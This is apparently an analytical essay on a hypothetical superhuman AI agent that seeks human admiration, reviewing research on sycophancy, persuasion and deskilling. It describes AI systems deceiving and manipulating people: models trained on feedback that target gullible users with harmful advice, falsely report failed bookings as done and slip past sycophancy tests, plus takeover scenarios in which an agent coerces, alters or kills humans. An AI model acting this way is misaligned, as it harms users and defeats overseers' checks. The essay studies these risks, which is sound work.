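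Michael Chwe's 1990 paper *Why Were Workers Whipped?* presents a closely related model. The employer can also punish the worker but cannot make her alternatives any worse, so she accepts a job with a risk of punishment only if she expects to do at least as well as she would elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this leaves out the main point of coercion, which is to make people accept terms they would otherwise reject. Force typically makes the relationship more efficient in Chwe's model but always lowers total welfare in theirs.

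Force is also rare in work that needs care or special skill. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is partly because a coerced worker who becomes more useful to her present master attracts more coercion, so she avoids skills that only he can use and learns ones that would help her elsewhere. Judging an AI's diagnoses well takes care and skill, and Maria would have little reason to get better at it if the agent threatened her.

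Superhuman monitoring would remove several of these limits. The employer in the model sees only whether the work succeeded. If he could see the worker's effort, he could pay a fixed wage for the effort he wanted, and guns that made the worker's alternatives worse by 4 would always cut that wage by 4. Guns would then be worth buying even to use against the worker who succeeds 20% of the time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky don't work through this case, but it follows from their assumptions. Guns would also become cheaper. One commenter on a post by Soares argues that several superintelligent police officers for every human would not cost much compared with feeding the humans. And an agent that controlled the whole planet could make everyone's alternatives as bad as it liked.

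Nobody can admire at will, so even perfect monitoring can't force Maria to admire the agent directly. But she controls things that lead to admiration. The agent could punish her for talking to its critics, dwelling on its mistakes or skipping the talks about its achievements, and after a year of this she might sincerely have a higher opinion of it. If monitoring cut the cost of a forced admirer to 50 and raised the intensity to 1, forcing people would score 20,000 × *d*, and free admirers would score higher only if *d* were below 0.05.

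That is much worse for free people than the 0.4 in the table, but engineered admirers still score 50 times as high as these closely watched ones. Force is most tempting before the agent can build admirers, because until then it needs humans to admire it.

### Agents that want something more particular

In the model, the agent always wants more admiration and doesn't care whose it is. An agent that wanted only a limited amount might not be safer. If it were content with a total of 1,000, it could get that from 1,000 free people by using all its resources. But if it valued engineered admiration at a tenth of the earned kind, it could get the same total with 1% of its resources and use the rest for whatever else it wanted.

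Free admirers would benefit more if the agent tired of each kind of admiration separately, as someone who has eaten plenty of bread may still want fruit. In a simple model of this, the agent maximises the square root of its score from free admirers plus the square root of its score from engineered ones. If it again values engineered admiration at a tenth as much as free admiration, it does best by spending about 1% of its budget on free admirers. That supports only ten people in the model, but 1% of what a superhuman agent might control could support everyone alive.

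The agent might instead care that its admirers are free but not who they are. It could then build independent judges instead of flatterers. They would admire it no more intensely than Maria does, but it would have no reason to discount their opinion. At a cost of 10 each, it could build 100,000 of them, for a score of 100,000 compared with 1,000 for free humans.

An agent attached to particular people, as a lover is, would not make that exchange. Suppose the model contains 500 people whose admiration the agent wants, and nobody else's counts. It can keep them all free for half its budget and score 500. For another 100 each, it can alter them to admire it ten times as intensely, which scores 5,000 × *d*. It can afford either option, so it will leave them alone only if *d* is below 0.1. Its attachment protects these people from being replaced but not from being altered. The attachment also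 ends when they die, and the agent could then selectively breed their descendants.

Some agents might refuse to induce admiration, however high the score. Setting *d* to 0 is weaker than such a refusal, because the agent may not be sure what counts as inducing. Philosophers still disagree about whether people bred to admire someone could admire them freely. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a method doesn't count as inducing, and the method would score 1,000,000 in that case, the expected score is 10,000, ten times the score from free admirers. A 1% doubt therefore has the same effect as a *d* of 0.01.

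A refusal avoids this problem if the agent treats it as a rule about its own actions and doesn't weigh it against the gain. The rule must still specify how much doubt is too much, because even a warmer bedside manner has a small chance of counting as manipulation, and an agent that refused to take any such chance could hardly speak to Maria.

### Whether a slight concern for people would be enough

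In the model, the agent has to choose between admirers because its resources are limited. A real superhuman agent might have so much that keeping every living human would take a negligible share of its resources, and then even a slight concern for them would be enough. Paul Christiano and Soares have argued about this at length.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them because it could use the energy in living things, or because it would take the sun's energy and let the Earth freeze. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival to it. When others point out that humans haven't killed all the cows, he replies that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

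Christiano replies that these gains are tiny. He guesses that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would therefore matter more to the AI than the resources it could get by killing them.

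The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the sun's light. Eight billion people each using 10 kilowatts, roughly what an American uses now, would need about a fifth of a trillionth of the sun's output.

Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, partly because several AIs might fight each other. An AI that gained a few days on its rivals could then end up with a much larger share of everything, so a month's delay would be a serious disadvantage. Agents competing for human admirers could face the same problem if the competition turned violent.

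The two also disagree about whether an AI would have even a slight concern. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints much of their exchange. In it, Christiano argues that humans, the only clever minds anyone has seen, would give more than a millionth of their resources to help weaker creatures get what they want. He thinks it would be strange to feel sure that AIs will care less than a millionth as much as that, particularly if their preferences are as messy and varied as human ones. He also distinguishes liking cows, which someone could satisfy better with "highly optimized cow-shaped objects", from caring about what actual cows want. A prestige drive is more like liking cows, because it is a liking for something that people produce.

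Soares replies that there are many ways to care about weaker creatures, and most of them would not be good for people. An AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting humans their wishes, and only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well. He doubts that humans have the right kind of concern either. He guesses that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach the aliens "the meaning of friendship" rather than simply give them what they wanted.

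Christiano thinks most people would ask the creatures first and try something else if they hated the proposed help, and that only a few utilitarians would press on. Soares worries more about creatures that agree to every step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen, which is also how Maria might come to adore the agent. But the exchange made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with random drives would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

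Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that an AI would still care about existing people after reflecting on its values. He expects that with enough thought he would conclude that beings alive now deserve no special consideration over beings who could exist. He thinks an AI that was kind to something human-like would probably prefer an exaggerated ideal of a human to real humans. Christiano doubts that people would give up nearly all their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to think, and suspects that a normal person would doubt it too.

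A prestige drive weakens the small-share argument. An agent willing to give up a millionth of everything it has to leave people as they are would do so if it were otherwise indifferent to them, because killing them would gain it at most a billionth. But a prestige-seeker could also gain admiration by altering people. Soares points out that an agent can easily deny even a millionth of its resources to one thing when a close alternative is better. Feeding Maria as she is takes almost the same resources as feeding a Maria who adores the agent. If humans were the agent's whole audience, altering them might multiply the admiration it receives by ten, and a concern worth a millionth of its resources would not stop it.

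The result changes if the agent has already built most of its audience. If it had a billion billion engineered admirers, making all eight billion living people adore it just as intensely would add less than one part in a hundred million to its total. A concern for people worth a millionth of that total would be enough to protect them. Among agents that care slightly about humans, one that still depends on them for admiration could therefore be more dangerous to people alive today than one that no longer does. If the agent had no concern for people, building the audience would only remove its last reason to keep them.

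## Checking what AI systems trained on human approval do to the people who approve

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so human approval has shaped chatbots more directly than it shaped Nero. But nobody has shown that a chatbot wants to be admired. Training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned high ratings, which could happen without the model caring what anyone thinks of it. We therefore can't learn from chatbots whether a prestige-seeker would prefer earned admiration, but we can see what happens to people when a model is trained hard to win their approval and influencing them is one way to get it.

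### Why ratings can reward seeming good

A company first trains a model to predict a vast amount of text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds of answer that score highly. The scoring system is often a second model, which the company trains on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer.

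Suppose Maria rates a diagnostic chatbot that guesses right half the time on hard cases. She approves of 90% of its right guesses, but she can't check everything, so she also approves of 70% of the wrong ones. When it admits that it doesn't know, she approves 60% of the time. Guessing wins her approval 80% of the time, so training will push the chatbot to guess. If she caught every wrong guess, guessing would win her approval only 45% of the time, less often than admitting ignorance.

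The chatbot could beat 80% by being right more often, which is what the company wants. It could also make its wrong guesses more convincing, or change Maria so that she approves more readily, which is Demski's hard problem of wireheading. All three would raise the score, which is the only signal the training process uses.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the point in training where models begin to show sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear to win their approval. They tested 13 versions of models from five openly available families. Versions trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version that had gone through later training dropped answers under objection. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly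 held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so learning from preferences is probably not the only cause.

### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

A company could also train its chatbot directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users click. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers used a small Llama model from Meta that already had safety training and mostly behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. As a booking assistant, it learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets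 when the booking had failed, because they couldn't see the error.

Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers also ran a version in which only a few of the users seeking help with personal problems would. They wrote background notes that made these few sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them, even when they made up just 2% of users, and encouraged harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

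An agent that wanted to be admired might find it very attractive to give bad advice to only two users in a hundred, if those two still rated it highly. The other ninety-eight could sincerely say it gives good advice, because they would never have seen it do otherwise.

Williams and colleagues tried to train the behaviour away. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect the manipulative models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the manipulative models scored no differently from the original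 model on these tests.

The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified bad advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that pride would restrain a superhuman agent. If training taught the agent to see manipulation as kindness, it could manipulate Maria and feel proud of it.

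The models were small and talked to simulated people. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic because users who took up a harmful habit always enjoyed it. They also trained models on longer conversations, of up to ten turns, and expected more manipulation. They didn't see significantly more, which they attribute to unstable training.

### The update that users liked

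A few months later, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the new version on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

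OpenAI's early assessment was that the sycophancy came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

OpenAI approved the update because the small number of users who tried it before release liked it. Most of the company's internal tests were also positive, but none of its release checks tested for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

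OpenAI describes this as a general change in manner, so it differs from the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced. But it happened in a real product with hundreds of millions of users, and their approval didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI undid the change in about a day, which nobody could do with an agent that outmatched its makers.

In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to users' long-term satisfaction. This makes sense for a chatbot, because someone who quits a job on its flattering advice may regret it by the following month. The same remedy could make a superhuman agent more dangerous, because people it brainwashed would stay satisfied.

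### Why people reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chatbots flatter people who ask for personal advice and how the flattery affects them. On average, the 11 models tested approved of what the user had done 49% more often than human advisers did. Some test cases came from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that they were, the models still took the person's side 51% of the time.

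In the most realistic of the experiments, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers made the chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial ones for half of the people and less agreeable for the other half. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In another experiment, these effects did not differ significantly between people who thought the advice came from a human and people who thought it came from an AI. The effects were stronger in people who thought the adviser was objective.

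People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, put the gap in rated quality at 9%. Training can amplify even a small difference if it recurs across many ratings. The earlier experiments summarised in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had similar results. After talking to agreeable models, people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and the models as less biased.

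Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed compliments they knew were empty. Cheng and Lee's participants mostly seem not to have noticed any flattery, and their approval went up as their judgement of their own conduct got worse. An agent that wanted Maria's admiration could increase it without threats or drugs by telling her she was right about everything. She would be free to stop listening but would probably keep coming back.

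### Evidence that approval need not corrupt

Agreeing with people is not always a fault, because they are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model backs a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They first checked whether human raters prefer agreeable answers. In one large collection of ratings by paid crowdworkers, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the two were equally agreeable in the remaining cases. Another collection, with raters from five countries, showed almost no preference (15.8% against 14.3%).

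The raters differed most when users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters. Voters on the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the five-country raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So an agent that seeks approval might behave much better with some judges than with others, in which case it would matter a great deal whether it could choose its judges.

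This weakens but doesn't refute the simple story that people love flattery and models learn from ratings to supply it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a collection of ratings are right, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement gets high ratings.

The team also looked at training in which another AI does the rating. They asked a model to write marking instructions for 20 harmless-sounding values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they were likely to favour sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model separately on each set of instructions, on a reversed set that favoured the opposite value, and on neutral instructions. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions,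 36.9% with the reversed ones and 37.9% with the neutral ones.

Training can therefore reduce sycophancy, but here it did so only to one percentage point below neutral. The reversed instructions weren't written to punish sycophancy itself, so instructions that were might reduce it further. The gap between the original and reversed instructions grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to almost 3 after a thousand, and was still widening when training stopped.

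Measurements of commercial models are more encouraging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt the model into agreeing with a particular kind of user. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of Anthropic's Claude models close to zero. The rates would hardly differ that much if approval training made heavy sycophancy inevitable. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer their makers' latest.

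All 14 models got worse when the researchers put a paragraph describing the user just before the message. The rise averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a description, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, and with 14% of those who seemed open to it. Presumably people surrounded by flatterers become less open to disagreement, which could lead the models to flatter them more.

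Even a model with near-zero scores may manipulate some users. The models that Williams and colleagues trained also did well on standard tests, because they behaved badly only with the few users who rewarded it. A company would have to look specifically for this selective behaviour, preferably in the conversations it trains on.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how language models behave when they compete for an audience. They asked two small models, Qwen and Llama, to sell a product, promote a political candidate or post about a news story. The model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people with different personalities commented and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In some runs, it also had to predict the audience's comments.

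After training, the models won more often, and in nine of the ten comparisons they also misbehaved more. Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's in about 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, which is accurate but makes disinformation sound more common than it was. In one case, the news story said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80. The models misbehaved despite instructions to be truthful.

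Llama was the exception. Its posts won slightly more often, and the share with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so competing for attention doesn't always increase disinformation.

The simulated people saw only the messages and could not compare them with the product description or the news story. They were in the same position as Maria when she approves of wrong guesses. Competition among agents would encourage honesty only to the extent that people could catch the lies or a rival was willing to expose them. El and Zou's contest allowed for neither, so it probably overstates how badly things would go with well-informed people. But it seems a fair model of people who know much less than the agents do, as all humans would compared with a superhuman agent.

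Some of this happens without any training. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite its own Twitter posts to make them more engaging. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, even when Pan told the model to avoid toxic posts. When four of these agents competed, both engagement and toxicity increased. Pan repeated the single-agent experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3 models and found the problem was worse in the larger ones.

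### How well AI can change minds

An agent has to be persuasive to win approval by influencing its judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader.

The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research, and could win £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group who had chatted about a non-political topic. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place,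 but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached humans.

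Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that the most persuasive conversations were the most densely packed with factual claims. They ran experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. In one of their training methods, a second model learned to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

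An agent that wants future admiration would also choose the reply that will change Maria's opinion most, though the goal in these experiments was agreement with a policy. The chatbot does not select for replies that are true, or that she would endorse if she saw how they had been chosen. Some of what it says will still be true, and she might be right to change her mind, but her new opinion would depend on which evidence it chose to show her.

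Suppose the colleague who found the 40 misfiled mistakes argues with the agent in front of Maria. He needs a minute and a half for each short reply. The agent answers at once, with five times as many words and more facts than he or Maria could check that day, so he may lose the argument even if he is right. It would help him if the agent had to keep to a human pace. People could impose that rule on today's chatbots, but not on an agent stronger than they are.

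When the 2025 team gave models personal information about the participant, it made them less than one point more persuasive on average. These experiments are therefore not evidence that AI has insight into individuals, and current models persuade Maria much as they would persuade anyone else. All the conversations were written and concerned policies and charities, on which people may hold weaker opinions than they do about a doctor's assistant they have worked with for years. A superhuman agent would presumably be as fast as today's models and have much better insight into people, and this research sets no limit on what it could do with both.

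### Language models as an audience

Williams and colleagues, like El and Zou, used language models as their audiences, partly because human audiences are expensive. A crude version of the manufactured admirer therefore already exists. It approves or disapproves in writing and costs very little, but there is no known reason to think it feels admiration.

In the master's thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tested whether language models defer to one another as people do. Two copies of the same small OpenAI model each rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each then saw the other's rating and could revise its own, and Barkett counted a revision towards the other's rating as deference. When the copies had equal standing, they deferred 42% and 44% of the time. When the instructions made one the senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee,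 the junior deferred 59% of the time and the senior 24%.

In an earlier pilot, Barkett gave the models only credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience, and these had almost no effect. Prestige works in roughly the opposite way, since signs of skill are enough to earn deference. The models deferred when their instructions specified whose judgement took precedence, which is closer to obeying a formal hierarchy.

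Barkett also paired the model with an older, weaker one and concludes that models respond more to real differences in ability than to assigned rank. The results don't support this very well. When the two models had equal standing, the weaker one deferred 78% of the time and the stronger one 76%, so there was hardly any hierarchy. A more mundane explanation is that two copies of one model often give the same rating, which leaves nothing to defer to, while two different models disagree more often and so have more chances to defer.

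The thesis covers one task and two OpenAI models that were already old, and it doesn't show that any model wants prestige. It does suggest that deference from an artificial audience is easy to get, since a couple of sentences in the instructions were enough to produce it. An agent that wanted only signs of rank could get as many as it liked from such an audience.

An agent could also use simulated audiences to practise winning human admiration, which might be worse for humans than being replaced. El and Zou showed real people sales pitches from a model they had trained entirely on simulated customers, next to pitches from the original model. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so learning to please simulated customers also made the model better at pleasing real ones, at least slightly. An agent could likewise try out millions of ways to be admired on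 models of Maria before speaking to her.

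## Checking what happens to admirers who are left free

Suppose the agent gives its admirers everything they could reasonably ask for. It threatens nobody, leaves the water supply alone, and lets people criticise it or walk away. Maria would still work beside something far better than she is at nearly everything she does. Over the years she could lose the ability to judge whether it deserves her admiration, or stop trying to judge.

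### Admirers who cannot check

Suppose Maria and the agent check the same 1,000 scans for tumours. The agent gets 10 wrong and Maria gets 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about roughly 108 scans, and the agent will be right about 99 of those. So Maria does best to give way whenever they disagree, but then all ten of the agent's mistakes get through, including about nine on scans she had judged correctly.

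In medicine, some of those mistakes will eventually show up in what happens to the patients. But if the agent advises her on raising her children or how to vote, it may never become clear who was right.

People had trouble judging whom to learn from long before AI. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews the evidence for the theory that prestige evolved as a way of making that choice. Learners often can't judge skill directly, because a good hunter of scattered big game, for example, may come home with nothing for reasons unrelated to skill. They rely on signs instead. Some come from the hunter himself, such as his age or his confidence, though he can fake confidence. Others come from the people around him, who watch him, copy him and do him favours. These are harder to fake, but they are only as reliable as those people's judgement.

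Reputation is sometimes a good sign of skill. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, researchers found that hunters with a high reputation shot more accurately, pulled a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, men whom villagers called important for their personal qualities knew no more than others about medicinal plants. That test was weak, because villagers mostly named men with official positions, and the researchers treated the most common answer about each plant as correct. Another Tsimane study found that people respected good hunters but gave them no extra say in village disputes, perhaps because hunting now matters less there. Jiménez and Mesoudi think it is hard to say convincingly whether prestige goes with skill in general. Life would probably change very fast around a superhuman agent, and they expect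 the link to be weakest in such conditions, since people may go on honouring skills that no longer matter.

People also rely on what others pay attention to even when they have better information. In an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, participants designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons and could copy one another's designs. In the first two seasons they could see how long other players had looked at each design, and they tended to copy the ones viewed longest. In the third season they could also see each design's score. Viewing time was unrelated to success in this game, but participants relied on it about as much as on the scores. This is a single study, and the first two seasons may have trained participants to follow viewing time.

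It is less clear how far admiration spreads beyond the field that earned it. Henrich and Gil-White expected it to spread, since a learner can't tell which of an expert's habits matter. Chudek and colleagues tested this on children aged three and four, who saw two adults make choices while bystanders paid attention to only one of them. The children copied the adult whom the bystanders watched. But children who had seen that adult choose only foods were not influenced by the adult's choice of artefacts, and vice versa. Jiménez and Mesoudi still suspect some spread among adults, given how much people listen to celebrities on subjects the celebrities know nothing about.

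They add that copying someone across fields makes sense if a general ability, such as intelligence, brings success in many fields at once. A superhuman agent is the extreme case. Its skill at diagnosis would give Maria good reason to trust it about her taxes. But it wouldn't give her good reason to trust it on questions where skill isn't what matters, such as what she ought to want from her life, and she could easily miss the difference.

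Copied admiration is also poor evidence. Admiration from five free judges multiplied the odds that the agent is wise by 243 only because they judged independently. If four of them had admired it just because Maria did, the five would have multiplied the odds by three. An agent could have eight billion free and sincere admirers and, if most of them copied others, learn little more from them than from the first few.

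### Flatterers who are under no pressure

Free admirers can also damage the one they admire. Park and colleagues' study of flattered chief executives is relevant because most of the flatterers did not work for the executive they flattered. In 2001, Park and colleagues wrote to the heads of 1,350 American companies with sales of more than $100 million, and they analyzed 451 of the 572 who replied. They also heard from 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with these executives. On average, each reported overstating the executive's insight into a strategic question 3.64 times in the past year and exaggerating their agreement with the executive's views 3.31 times. Nobody was forcing them, though many had something to gain, such as a recommendation for a seat on another board.

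The researchers measured overconfidence as the gap between an executive's rating of their own judgement and the rating these other people gave it. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident (a correlation of .24), and more overconfident executives changed their company's strategy less (−.26). Both correlations are modest. The result held in a smaller group of 313 executives when the researchers controlled for each one's overconfidence the year before, which makes it less likely that the link exists only because overconfident people attract flattery.

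Park et al. counted how often colleagues brought each executive negative information about matters such as results and competitors, and found that the counts were unrelated to flattery. So flattery seems to have affected how executives interpreted bad news, not how much of it they heard. Earlier research suggests a reason: people are quick to recognise flattery aimed at someone else but much slower when they are the target. An agent with perfect records of its own mistakes could make the same error if its prestige drive worked like a human one. It might decide, for example, that the hospitals were to blame for its wrong diagnoses. People's honest opinions might be the last outside check on such an agent, and people could remove that check by being nice to it.

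Flattery leaves little real admiration behind. INSEAD Knowledge describes research by Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald in which managers who flattered their chief executive quickly came to resent that person. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) finds, across seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 participants in total, that leaders also risk looking naive when others see them reward flatterers. An agent that wanted sincere admiration would therefore have a selfish reason not to reward compliments it recognised as flattery.

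### Whether admirers keep their skills

Maria can catch nine of the agent's ten mistakes only while she is still good at reading scans. Suppose she gets out of practice and is wrong about 200 scans in 1,000 instead of 100. She would still catch eight of the ten mistakes, but she would disagree with the agent about 206 scans and be right about only those eight. About one in 26 of her objections would be justified, down from one in 12. She would then have even more reason to defer to the agent, and so less reason to practise.

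Two studies of doctors who look for growths in the bowel are directly relevant. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of them, in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out suspicious spots. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of cases in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the fall.

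Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using a similar AI. The 13 Norwegian doctors they studied did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using it. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had the AI, 39.5% while they had it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers allowed for differences between the patients, the last figure was not reliably different from the first. The six experienced doctors hardly changed. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but didn't leave them better or worse afterwards. With so few doctors, though, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

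Randomised experiments isolate the cause better, though they are short and mostly use simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI model to help with fraction problems, then took it away without warning. On the next three problems they got 57% right, while people who had worked alone throughout got 74% right, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded weak participants in a way that favoured the people working alone. They corrected this in a second experiment, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations. The AI users also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but in the second this difference could have been chance.

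Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss when they asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later unaided test, or about 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the task significantly faster. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, in which those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but showed no difference in learning from the others.

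In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about a topic such as gene editing and writing an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test they then took without it, and 0.21 higher a week later.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because people's later performance varied a lot with how they used the AI. In Liu's second experiment, the 61% of those with the AI who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the later problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who worked alone. Contractor and Reyes found that gains lasted among students who had the AI explain things and faded among those who had it write for them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern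 in logic puzzles, where later skill depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. In all three studies people chose how to use the AI, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who asks for answers, although Liu's groups did about equally well on a pretest.

So free admirers don't have to become incompetent. But getting answers was the most common use in Liu's experiment, and in the puzzle experiment people asked for more help when it cost them less. A superhuman agent could give everyone excellent answers at no cost for life. None of these studies lasted longer than a few years, and most of the experiments lasted under an hour.

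### Whether they go on thinking for themselves

Admirers could stay skilled and still all come to think alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites experiments in which people who wrote essays with a language model produced less varied arguments than people writing alone, and in which ideas from a model made each story better but the stories more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those who had none. That difference may reflect what the model wrote more than what the participants believed. And in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the essays of students who had AI were no more alike than those of the other students.

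*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) reports that opinions stayed most diverse in a network of only people and converged faster in one that mixed people with AI models. But the researchers ran each network just once, so this is very weak evidence.

Some people already hand their judgement over completely to an AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't their own, or acting against their values. The most common severe problem, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a few cases users called the AI "Master" or "guru", asked its permission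 for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Others sent romantic messages it had written for them and later regretted it, giving reasons such as "it wasn't me".

Nobody had pushed these users into this, and they seem to have liked it, since conversations that the researchers flagged as moderately or severely risky got more thumbs-up than average. These conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, although that could be because different users were giving feedback.

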